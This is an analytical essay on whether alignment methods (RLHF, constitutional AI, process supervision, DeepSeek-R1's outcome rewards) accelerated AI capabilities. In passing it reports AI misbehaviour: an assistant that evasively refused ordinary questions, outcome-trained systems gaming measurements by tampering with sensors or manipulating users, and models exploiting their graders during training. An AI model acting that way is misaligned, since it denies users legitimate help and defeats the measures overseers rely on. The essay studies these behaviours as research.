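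A reviewer would reduce *d* to account for rivals' work. Other groups were training models on collections of public language tasks with instructions attached, such as FLAN and T0. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on each collection, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Bai and colleagues also mention Google's LaMDA, a similar model that learned from human ratings without reinforcement learning. Competitors therefore had weaker substitutes, and could probably have developed RLHF themselves within a year or two of seeing a need for it, so *d* could still be several months.

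To justify this, RLHF would have had to bring adequate safety forward by more. Ouyang and colleagues argued that RLHF was an important building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems, and that working on real products showed them what worked. They accepted that they weren't directly working on the problems that arise only with such systems. If those proposals are the slowest part of alignment, having RLHF early could save a lot of time. Someone who thinks, like Soares, that new concepts are the slowest part would put *s* near zero, and RLHF would then fail this test.

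By 2022, MIRI's nondisclosure rule could have kept little secret, because the method had been public since 2017. OpenAI could still have withheld its recipe for large models and its evidence that the recipe improved a model more than a hundredfold increase in size did. But nondisclosure applies to research results, and OpenAI was selling access to the model, so competitors could have seen how well it followed instructions without reading a paper. Anthropic's categories still led to the same judgment as in 2017, and Anthropic later defended RLHF as real safety research.

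The capabilities correlation could at most have helped to interpret the safety results, since it wouldn't have shown whether RLHF made models more capable. TruthfulQA's high correlation dates from 2024, after the cut-off, and the correlation seems to have been weaker among earlier models. A researcher who computed it in January 2022, with few instruction-following models to include, might have found TruthfulQA fairly independent of capability and given RLHF more credit for safety than the later figures would support.

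### Whether Hendrycks and Mazeika predicted the externality

Hendrycks and Mazeika published their judgement on preference learning in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. They noted that some people regard modelling user preferences as a safety goal, but wrote that it "can have predictable capabilities externalities", depending on the preferences. They argued that users prefer smarter models, and observed that search engines, advertising, recommendation and translation systems already used human feedback to improve. They suggested modelling more timeless human values instead, such as friendship, knowledge and pleasure.

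Hendrycks and Mazeika's view of RLHF is worth very little as a prediction of its technical effect, since they already knew about InstructGPT and cite the paper by Bai and colleagues, which had reported gains on almost every evaluation. Their X-Risk Sheet adds little independent support. Question 12 lists helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions among the general capabilities, so any author who trains an assistant to be helpful has to tick that box, whatever the measurements show. Hendrycks and Mazeika may have had good reasons to list those items, but they wrote the list when everyone in the field could see that RLHF improved exactly those things.

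They have a better claim to have foreseen what came after ChatGPT, since the warning was in print before anyone knew how popular ChatGPT would be. But they predicted only the direction of the effect, not its size, and didn't suggest that it would come through investment and competition between companies, which people argued about in 2023.

The argument's main premise was already available in 2017, because companies had long used clicks and ratings to improve their products. Someone who applied the argument to Christiano and colleagues' paper then would have correctly flagged it as likely to advance capabilities, five years before the result was obvious. Nobody did so in the published record, not even Critch and Krueger in 2020, so the argument may only seem easy in retrospect.

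The argument also has implications that InstructGPT hadn't settled. One is that the externality depends on which preferences a model learns. Bai and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons, one in which people chose the more helpful answer and one in which they chose the more harmful. A more capable model should do better on the first set, but it has no obvious advantage on the second, since refusing to help plan a bank robbery doesn't take much intelligence. If Hendrycks and Mazeika are right, most of the externality should come from the helpfulness comparisons. A team could check this by training one model on each set and running the same benchmarks on both.

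Users presumably prefer smarter answers from a small model too, yet RLHF lowered the small models' scores, which the argument that "users prefer smarter models" doesn't explain. Perhaps the small models had too little capacity to learn what people liked without losing something else. If so, the argument predicts the direction of the effect only above a certain size, and nobody could have derived that size from the argument. Above that size, the argument has held up well. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found strong correlations between general capability and two common tests of user preference, as the argument would suggest.

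### What would have happened without RLHF

Christiano published his own assessment, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, on 25 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. He still thought the work had been worthwhile, partly because more ambitious alignment proposals, such as debate, need the same methods for learning from expensive human judgements. He also thought that people learn more about how human feedback fails by building the system than by arguing about it.

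He gave several reasons for thinking that RLHF had done little to speed up AI:

- Training on good examples works nearly as well, and cruder fixes can deal with many of the obvious problems.
- Companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially.
- Safety researchers are a small share of the field and mostly aren't trying to advance capabilities, so their accidental contribution should be small too.
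- Without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer and then caught up faster, which would cancel most of the delay.

In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, bringing powerful AI closer by a few days (0.3% of three years is about three days). He called these figures wild guesses, and put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not in the top ten.

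The critic who put ChatGPT's effect at $10 billion of investment disagreed with most of this in the replies to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He or she argued that demonstrations are harder to produce and give less control, for example over offensive output, which had ruined earlier chatbots. The critic added that no capabilities-focused laboratory had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, whose founders largely came from OpenAI. Christiano answered that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because the underlying models were far weaker. He thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without the earlier work. The critic didn't accept Schulman as an independent case, because Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had convinced him that it was removing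 a commercial bottleneck.

The critic also claimed to have made this argument before ChatGPT, over about two years of conversations, and that people working on RLHF denied it was a bottleneck. By this account, Christiano had reasoned that if RLHF were so valuable, more capabilities researchers would already be working on it. The critic admitted to possibly misremembering the details, but if the account is accurate, the argument was a real prediction about RLHF's commercial effect, and a better one than anything in the X-Risk Sheet. The reasoning attributed to Christiano also shows a risk in applying a differential test, because competitors may be absent only because they haven't yet noticed how valuable something is.

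Both sides looked for a natural experiment. Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained the first by supervised learning and the second with RLHF, and comparisons he had seen suggested a real but modest improvement. Other commenters noted that text-davinci-003 might also have had different pretraining data. Text-davinci-002 had also used human feedback, since it learned from outputs that human reviewers rated highly, so the comparison isolates only the reinforcement learning. One person who had tried both kinds of model in small Turing tests found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation.

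The critic's example was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft put into its Bing search engine in early 2023. The critic considered Sydney economically unviable and took this as a sign of what chatbots would have been like without RLHF. But Sydney is a single product, and the claim that Microsoft trained it by the next-best method instead of RLHF was an outside observer's guess.

In the InstructGPT results, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 73% of the time over those of a same-sized model trained only on human demonstrations. That is hard to describe as "nearly as well", but imitation alone had already improved considerably on GPT-3, so RLHF didn't determine whether there was a product. The comparison also somewhat favours RLHF, because the demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts while the reward model learned from rankings on another 33,000. OpenAI might have narrowed the gap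 by spending the money for those rankings on more demonstrations.

Another commenter told Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that most research has an effect by making something happen sooner or differently, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefit. This is right, but research can also do harm by making something happen sooner or differently. If RLHF was inevitable, both the benefit and the harm of his work were smaller, but that doesn't show which was larger.

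Christiano thought that in the most likely world without RLHF, cruder alternatives would have worked just as well. The critic expected chatbots in that world to be like Sydney and investment to grow more slowly. They disagree largely about how good a chatbot can be when trained on demonstrations alone. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they couldn't afford the experiment that would test this, a comparison of RLHF with training on an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations. OpenAI could have run it on customers' prompts before January 2022, and it would have narrowed the range for *d* more than any of the tests did.

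## Constitutional AI judged on what was known in December 2022

RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human comparisons, and a developer that changes its mind about what makes a good answer has to collect new ones. Bai and colleagues hoped constitutional AI would remove much of this work. They also wanted AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, and training goals to be stated in a short list of principles that anyone could read. Finally, they wanted to fix a fault in Anthropic's earlier assistant, which had learned from human feedback to be helpful and harmless but often dodged sensitive questions. For example, when asked about the best career path for a woman, it replied that it was unable to respond.

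### The experiment

Bai and colleagues trained models of several sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters. The supervised stage, in which an assistant criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers, used 182,831 prompts. People wrote fewer than a quarter of them, and a model wrote the rest. The assistant revised each answer four times, guided by a list of 16 principles. Its criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when the researchers skipped the criticisms and asked only for a revision. The researchers added ordinary helpful answers to the training data so that the model would stay useful.

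In the reinforcement stage, the judging model made one comparison for each of those prompts, using another list of 16 principles. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. People supplied 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, so about 57% of the labels came from a model. The researchers also tried letting the judging model reason in writing before it chose. This made it so confident that the assistant learned to give more extreme responses unless the researchers limited the judging model's probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

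Crowdworkers evaluated the assistants by talking to them and choosing between pairs of answers. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Only differences between the scores are meaningful, and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

Constitutional AI produced assistants that were less harmful than the RLHF assistants at a given level of helpfulness. The supervised stage alone produced an assistant that was less helpful than both RLHF versions and more harmful than the one trained on human comparisons about harm. Training for too long caused problems such as harsh replies and stock reassurances like "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

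The harmlessness comparison is somewhat biased in favour of constitutional AI. When two answers were equally harmless, crowdworkers were told to prefer one that explained its objections over an evasive one. But the RLHF assistant had learned from older comparisons, in which people picked the more harmless answer and so probably rewarded evasiveness. Part of its lower score therefore reflects a change in what the researchers wanted. New human labels would have made the comparison fairer, but constitutional AI is meant to avoid the expense of collecting them.

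### A better assistant or a cheaper training signal

Constitutional AI could advance capabilities by making an assistant more useful. It could also make the training signal cheaper for every later assistant, because a model does work that developers used to pay people to do.

The evidence that constitutional AI made an assistant more useful was modest. An assistant that answers questions about careers is more useful than one that refuses, but people still supplied all the helpfulness comparisons. Constitutional AI looks much like the move from model A to model B that Hendrycks and Mazeika describe, which increases safety and leaves general capability about the same.

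The evidence for a cheaper training signal came from the paper's plans. Bai and colleagues expected that developers could eventually train a model to be helpful and follow instructions without human feedback, starting from a pretrained model and extensive prompting. They also noted that AI feedback lowered the barrier to experimentation and could fully automate repeated updates to a preference model.

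Benchmark scores for one model may not show this at all. Suppose two developers each need eight weeks for a round of training, including five to collect and check human labels. One developer switches to AI labels that are just as good and take almost no time. After one round, the two models get the same scores, and a reviewer who compares them finds no externality. But the developer with AI labels now needs only three weeks per round, so it can complete 17 rounds in a year while its competitor completes six.

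### Applying the tests

| Test | More useful assistant | Cheaper training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Nondisclosure by default | Withhold, unless a safety benefit justifies release | Same |
| Sorting by kind | Alignment | Alignment |
| Differential progress | Probably passes | No verdict |
| X-Risk Sheet | Weak warning | Warning, if the authors look beyond harmlessness |
| Paired measurements | Little or no externality | Missed, unless the team also tries AI labels for general tasks |
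| Capabilities correlation | No verdict | No verdict |

Someone at Anthropic could easily have named the safety benefit that MIRI's rule requires for a release, since the method made assistants less harmful and the goals of their training easier to inspect. As with RLHF in 2017, this would not have required anyone to consider capabilities. Keeping the method secret could have achieved more than keeping RLHF secret in 2022, because the method was new, but other groups were close to it. Bai and colleagues cite several papers on models that criticise or improve their own outputs, including OpenAI's work on criticising summaries, and describe some of these methods as very similar to their own supervised stage.

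In the differential test, *d* is the number of months by which a more useful assistant brought dangerous capabilities forward. It was probably small, because Constitutional AI mainly changed how the assistant handled harmful or sensitive requests. The method would therefore have passed the test with even a small gain in safety.

The estimate of *d* for a cheaper training signal depends on which labels a model can supply, and nobody had good evidence on that in December 2022. If a model can judge only harm, developers save part of the cost of making an assistant polite and safe. If it can also judge helpfulness, code or mathematical reasoning, *d* could be several months, though it is limited because other groups were close behind.

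The safety gain (*s*) was just as uncertain. When people can no longer check the work of AI systems, they will probably need help from other AI systems, and early experience with AI supervisors could save a lot of time if developing them is the slowest part of alignment. Anthropic's March 2023 post described optimistic scenarios in which RLHF and constitutional AI are already largely sufficient for alignment, and harder ones in which the company would rely increasingly on research that finds flaws in such methods. Someone who expects the optimistic scenarios could also think that alignment would have gone well without constitutional AI, so *s* is uncertain even on that view.

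Hendrycks and Mazeika had published the X-Risk Sheet six months earlier. Question 12 lists efficiency and "recursive self-improvement" among its general goals, so an author who thought about cheaper labels would have had to tick its box. As with RLHF, though, the list is so long that readers would learn little from a tick. Question 7, in the part of the sheet on reducing risk, gives authors a reason to see cheaper labels as an advantage, because it counts against approaches that depend strongly on expert supervision or human reliability. Constitutional AI does comparatively well here because it needs fewer human judgements, which is also why it could speed up training.

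Bai and colleagues' statement on broader impacts comes close to answering question 10, in which authors argue against their own work, although they didn't fill in a sheet. They wrote that their ideas "have a dual use", like most methods for controlling AI behaviour, because making it easier to train models to do what their creators intend also makes it easier to train harmful ones. They added that the supervised stage might be particularly accessible, since it doesn't require an efficient system for reinforcement learning. They also worried that developers who need less human feedback might deploy models that people hadn't thoroughly tested and observed. In the method's favour, they noted that people might no longer have to do the unpleasant work of tricking models into harmful answers.

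These are reasonable concerns, but they are about misuse and oversight. Bai and colleagues didn't mention that cheaper feedback could help developers build more capable models sooner, although they expected such feedback to replace human labels for helpfulness too.

The assistant would have done well on paired measurements, though the measurements had some gaps. Bai and colleagues measured helpfulness by crowdworkers' choices, not by general benchmarks like those in Anthropic's April 2022 paper on RLHF. A reviewer could fairly have asked for benchmark scores, but those wouldn't have shown how much labour the method saved. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend checking whether others could use a method to increase general capabilities. To do that, Anthropic would have had to replace the human labels for helpfulness with AI labels too, then compare the result with ordinary RLHF. It had the models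 and data to try this. Reporting the hours of human work per round would also have helped.

The capabilities correlation didn't exist yet, but the paper contains a rough precursor. Bai and colleagues tested whether models could pick the more helpful, honest and harmless answer in 438 pairs. Larger models did better, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. By the standard that Ren and colleagues later proposed, this looks like a benchmark on which ordinary progress in AI could be mistaken for progress in safety. The result matters for capabilities mainly because it implies that the training signal improves whenever the judging model does.

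### Anthropic's own view of the speed-up

Anthropic's March 2023 post classifies constitutional AI as alignment capabilities research. Earlier in the post, Anthropic argues that the transition to very powerful AI could be especially fast if people use advanced AI in AI research. It saw early signs of this in code models that make researchers more productive and in "Constitutional AI reducing our dependence on human feedback".

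Better code models would presumably count as capabilities research under Anthropic's definitions and Constitutional AI would not, even though Anthropic mentioned them together as signs of acceleration. This isn't a contradiction, because the categories are based on the aim of the research and not its effect. But someone who relied on them would have missed an effect of Constitutional AI that Anthropic itself had noticed.

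The post appeared less than three months after the paper, and by then Anthropic was deploying Claude and already describing its reduced dependence on human feedback. Outsiders had little time to judge the method before Anthropic adopted it, and few had a suitable 52-billion-parameter assistant to test it on, so in practice only Anthropic could have tested it thoroughly beforehand.

### The spread of AI feedback

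Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google pointed out in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) that Bai and colleagues hadn't directly compared human and AI feedback. Lee's team trained models with each kind and had people compare the results with a baseline that had no reinforcement learning. For summaries, people preferred the model trained on human feedback to the baseline 73% of the time, and the one trained on AI feedback 71%. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 64% and 63%. Neither difference between human and AI feedback was statistically significant. In a separate test of harmlessness, people rated 88% of answers harmless after training with AI feedback, compared with 76% after human feedback and 64% for the baseline.

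The result for helpful dialogue matters most here because Bai and colleagues had left that to future work, and it suggests that AI feedback wasn't limited to harmlessness. Lee and colleagues also found that reward models trained on AI labels agreed with people's preferences less often than those trained on human labels (67.8% against 76.0% of the time for helpful dialogue), even though the final assistants were about equally good. A team that judged AI feedback by the accuracy of its reward models would have underestimated it.

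Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling a pair of Reddit summaries cost about $0.06 with a model and $0.67 with a person. At those prices, the 182,831 AI comparisons in the constitutional AI experiment would have cost about $11,000, compared with $122,000 if people had made them. That saving is small for a company that trains large models. Saving time and being able to change the objective without hiring people again probably matter more.

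In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, training started from the same model that gave the rewards. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University (2024) went further and let the judge improve along with the assistant. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them out of five by written criteria, such as relevance and clarity. The researchers trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest, then repeated the process with the new model.

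| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings when grading | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on the initial examples | 9.94% | 78.7% | 69.34 |
| After one round of its own feedback | 15.38% | 80.4% | 69.31 |
| After two rounds | 20.44% | 81.7% | 69.37 |

The model became better at following instructions and somewhat better at supplying its own training signal, while its MMLU score barely changed and its scores on several other general benchmarks fell slightly. Paired measurements with these benchmarks would have suggested no externality, or even an alignment tax. But the model's answers more than doubled in length, which may have helped it win comparisons, and Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off. They had not yet done any safety evaluation, so AI feedback had by then become a way to build better assistants whether or not they were safer.

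Their method did little to improve mathematics and logical reasoning, a weakness researchers worked on in 2025. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a model that judges individual steps of its mathematical reasoning instead of whole answers. Simonds and Lopez (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, relied on the fact that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Their models judged their own answers to number puzzles and integration problems without seeing the correct solutions. A model with 7 billion parameters that also wrote its own practice problems improved by 8% and outperformed GPT-4o at integration. Simonds and Lopez hoped that such methods would speed up progress where training data is scarce. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) treats skill at judging as part of a model's general ability, which makes it harder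 to regard a better AI supervisor as a gain for safety alone.

Developers also use written criteria to judge much more than harm. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback spread from replacing human preference labels to grading answers by rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. Rubrics make reinforcement learning possible on tasks where no program can check the answer. A 2026 statistical survey with the same main title calls constitutional AI an influential example of replacing human evaluators at much lower cost. The developer uses the probability that a model prefers an answer in place of the probability that a person does, so any bias in the model's judgement can carry over into training.

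It is hard to say how much of this Anthropic brought forward. Lee and colleagues credit Bai and colleagues with the first work on reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and Yuan and colleagues also discuss it as earlier work. But grading with a language model is a fairly obvious idea once language models can follow instructions, and other groups were already working on self-criticism in 2022. Some automatic training, such as reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check, also draws little on constitutional AI. If another group would have published a similar method within a year, Anthropic brought AI feedback forward by at most about a year, and dangerous capabilities by less, since feedback is only one limit on progress.

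## Process supervision judged on what was known by May 2023

Constitutional AI changed who grades a model's answers, while people who favour process supervision want the grader to look at each step towards the result instead of the result itself. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun that other researchers cite as *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, illustrates the idea with the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood the plan and the parts, not because they had watched a series of similar telescopes succeed.

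### The safety case

Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that a system trained on outcomes will eventually learn to game the way people measure them. A clever enough system will tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is an easier way to get a good score. When people instead reward a step because it makes sense, there is no outcome measure to game. They also thought process supervision would change what AI is good at. Developers can easily collect outcomes for tasks such as keeping people watching videos or designing toxic molecules. Grading steps would let AI also help with policy, alignment research and forecasts that span decades, where outcomes are hard to collect.

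In its March 2023 post, Anthropic compared process-oriented learning to practising with a coach who cares more about your technique than about whether you win. It expected people to keep understanding what AI systems do, because someone would have to understand the purpose of each step before rewarding it. Graders could also penalise steps towards deception or acquiring resources. Anthropic thought this might be the most promising way to train safe systems up to human level and somewhat beyond, and wanted to know when combining it with outcome-based training causes problems.

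*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that is rewarded for its users' total satisfaction and so might nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action by itself, the assistant may still nudge them, but training doesn't encourage this, because the assistant isn't rewarded for the later change in their preferences.

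They also acknowledged the weaknesses. Process supervision requires someone who understands the task well enough to judge the steps. A company can train AI to lay out computer chips by measuring power consumption and area, but grading the design process would take detailed expert knowledge. The reasoning that a language model writes down also doesn't necessarily match the computation that produces its answer. The safety case was mostly an argument about future systems, and nobody could yet test it on such systems.

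Better performance was part of the plan for process supervision from the start. Ought expected strong pressure to train systems on outcomes, because engineers can almost always improve a system on a given metric by training the whole system for it, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that impressive results from process supervision would change researchers' tastes, so a large capability gain would have been good news for them, as it was for people who wanted a low alignment tax.

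### Experiments on school and competition maths

The technique OpenAI published in May 2023 grew out of earlier work on getting more maths problems right. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) addressed the difficulty that performance improved too slowly as models got larger. A rough extrapolation suggested that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, over 50,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the paper's problems with ordinary training.

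"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" introduced GSM8K, a benchmark of 8,500 problems that a bright middle school student could solve in two to eight steps. It also described a verifier, a model trained to predict whether a solution reaches the right final answer. At test time, a model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and the verifier picked one. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With the smaller model tested, adding more solutions helped up to about 400, after which performance fell. The paper suggests this may be because a longer search turns up wrong solutions that the verifier wrongly rates highly.

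Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, used the same problems to compare outcome and process supervision on a model with 70 billion parameters. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and goes out three times a day. The model's final answer of 12 masks every two days was correct, but one of its steps read "there are 2 days in a day".

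| How the model learned | How it chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Wrong reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for right answers | Grader trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Grader trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
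| Imitating human solutions | Grader trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Models that imitated human solutions reasoned much better than those rewarded for right answers, but their final answers were only slightly better. Human step labels added little further improvement. The graders in the last two rows differ by less than a percentage point on each measure, and the raters disagreed so often that the true figure for the last row could be between 0.5% and 6.5%. The grader trained on final answers had apparently learned to check steps, since its judgements agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time.

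Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be specific to maths, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer. In other fields, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction. So maths was convenient for studying process supervision, but process supervision would probably do more for safety in other fields.

Lightman and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with 800,000 step labels for training their process grader, compared with about 10,000 for Uesato and colleagues. They started from the base version of GPT-4 and used MATH, a harder benchmark of competition-style problems. When their grader chose among many solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. It beat both a grader trained on final answers and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions.

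That comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two graders had learned from different solutions. The outcome grader's training set was about ten times larger, while people had mostly labelled solutions that were wrong but convincing. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with small models on identical data, letting the large process grader stand in for the human labellers. Process supervision still won clearly. They also tried over 200 questions from recent exams, which the model could not have seen in training:

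| Exam | Outcome grader | Process grader | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (competitions) | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All questions | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

"Let's Verify Step by Step" attributes the difference between its result and DeepMind's to the amount of data. A little process supervision does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision does better only with many more step labels. A reviewer who knew only DeepMind's experiment would have had no reason to expect that improvement.

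Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), limited the claim to "at least in the math domain". It opened with the new record in mathematics, then said the method also benefits alignment because it directly trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse. But the step labels had trained only the grader, not the model that wrote the solutions. The researchers also scored the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so they supported the safety benefit by argument rather than measurement.

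### Applying the tests before and after the paper

Before starting, OpenAI could have drawn on its earlier work on verifiers, the two statements of the safety case, and DeepMind's comparison. By the time it published, it also had its own results.

| Test | Decision to begin | Decision to publish, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nondisclosure by default | Keep the project internal | Withhold, unless a safety benefit justifies release |
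| Sorting by kind | Alignment | Alignment |
| Differential progress | Probably passes | No verdict |
| X-Risk Sheet | Warning | Stronger warning |
| Paired measurements | Little or no externality | Externality, in mathematics |
| Capabilities correlation | No verdict | No verdict |

Under Anthropic's categories, process supervision is alignment research at both dates. Alignment capabilities research includes methods that make systems more reliable, which was the stated aim of Lightman and colleagues, and Anthropic listed process-oriented learning among its own safety projects. But Cobbe and colleagues had used a very similar method in 2021. They too trained a grader, sampled many solutions and kept the best, and three of them worked on both papers. Because their stated aim was to solve more problems, the 2021 paper counts as capabilities research, which Anthropic generally wouldn't publish.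 Sorting by aim would therefore have meant withholding the weaker method from 2021 and publishing the stronger one from 2023.

Paired measurements lead to a different conclusion at each date. DeepMind's figures look almost like Hendrycks and Mazeika's ideal move from model A to model B, with far fewer reasoning errors and nearly the same number of right answers. OpenAI's figures show a gain of about nine percentage points over the outcome grader on the fresh exams. A reviewer would have had to call that gain an externality, since solving maths and science problems is close to what most people mean by general capability. OpenAI did not report the matching figure for reasoning errors, but it could have asked its labellers to check a few hundred of the chosen solutions for wrong steps, as DeepMind had done.

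Even before the experiment, an author filling in the X-Risk Sheet would have had to concede a lot. Capabilities researchers already competed on maths benchmarks (question 11), the sheet's list of general goals includes reasoning (question 12), and people's general cognitive ability strongly predicts how well they do at maths (question 13). After the experiment, the author would also have had to concede a gain in efficiency, because Lightman and colleagues made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient by choosing which solutions to label. Question 7, on dependence on human supervision, also counts against a method that needs hundreds of thousands of human judgements. The warning was useful here, but an author would tick the same boxes for almost any paper about mathematical reasoning.

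For the differential-progress test, *d* (how many months sooner dangerous capabilities arrive) looked small at the outset because DeepMind had found similar final-answer error rates with process and outcome supervision, and outcome supervision needed only one to four tokens of human input per question, compared with hundreds for a written solution. After OpenAI's results, *d* was clearly larger, though DeepMind had published a comparable method six months earlier and could have scaled it up.

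The safety gain *s* depends on whether lessons from maths carry over to tasks where nobody can check the outcome. If supervising such tasks is the slowest part of alignment, early practice could save much time. But Uesato and colleagues had given reasons to expect maths to be unrepresentative, and Lightman and colleagues said that nobody knew how far their results would generalise. A reviewer could therefore defend almost any value of *s*, and so could justify either verdict.

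OpenAI published all the step labels along with the paper, so someone following MIRI's rule would have had to decide about both. OpenAI released the labels to encourage related research, which is a plausible safety benefit. But the labels were also the expensive part, and a competitor could train on them directly. Releasing the paper and sharing the labels only with safety researchers would have been a reasonable compromise, though the rule itself would not have prompted it.

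The capabilities correlation didn't exist until 2024, and it would have required a safety benchmark that could be scored across many models. The obvious candidates were the maths benchmarks in these experiments. Ren and colleagues later included GSM8K in their general capability score, so anyone who treated a better GSM8K result as progress in safety would have been measuring capability instead.

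### The complaint of 2024

Ren and colleagues made roughly this complaint about the wider field. They remarked that "scalable oversight", once a name for supervising AI on tasks that people can't check, had come to mean process-based feedback and better maths scores. Their more basic objection was that a developer who wants an AI system to surpass people will need better feedback than people can give, regardless of any concern for safety, so scalable oversight may just be capabilities research for a later stage.

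Part of their explanation was "safety by association". If a well-known safety researcher or a safety team publishes a paper, readers tend to accept it as safety work, even when it is "one reframing and a new author list away" from an ordinary capabilities paper. The verifier papers of 2021 and 2023 fit this description fairly well. Jan Leike co-authored the second, which has a section on alignment.

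The complaint applies better to the maths results than to the idea behind them. In the DeepMind experiment, two models got almost the same share of answers right but differed greatly in how often their reasoning was sound, so even in school maths, right answers are not a reliable sign of sound reasoning. A benchmark that scored reasoning errors separately would have shown that difference. Ren and colleagues also wrote with hindsight, so their remark is not evidence that anyone could have foreseen the drift in 2022.

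### Rewards for right answers

From late 2024, several companies released reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The best-documented early example is R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its developers graded final answers rather than individual steps, although *Let's Verify Step by Step* might have led one to expect that such models would be trained with step-by-step grading.

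*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, whose rewards came from simple rules. A program checked whether the final answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm scored each answer by how many standard deviations its reward was above or below the group's average. Suppose four of the 16 are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right answer scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes everything in the right answers more likely, including any bad steps.

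During this training, R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek used no neural network to grade the reasoning, "whether outcome-based or process-based", because it had seen models learn to exploit such graders in large-scale training. Retraining the graders to counter this would also have taken a lot of compute.

According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs R1's development, DeepSeek tried step-level graders early on. It gave them up partly because nobody could clearly define where one step of general reasoning ends and the next begins, or reliably tell whether a given step was right. The graders were also models, so the model being trained could learn to exploit their errors. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a mild form of this in 2021, when searching through more than 400 solutions made results worse. Reinforcement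 learning gives a model far more opportunity to exploit a grader. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 rounds of 512 answers, about 5.3 million in total, and the model changed after every round.

R1 could most likely do without step-level graders because maths and code have answers a program can check, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The guide adds that models rewarded only for results learn to notice and correct their own mistakes, and that grading every step would have prevented this. The last claim is more speculative, since testing it would require a comparable model trained with good step labels. For subjective tasks such as creative writing, rewards for results alone may not be enough, according to the guide.

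R1 also bears out one of the worries behind process supervision. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to follow but slightly lowered performance. That loss was a small, ordinary alignment tax for keeping reasoning readable, which supporters of process supervision wanted to do.

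### Step-level grading in 2025 and 2026

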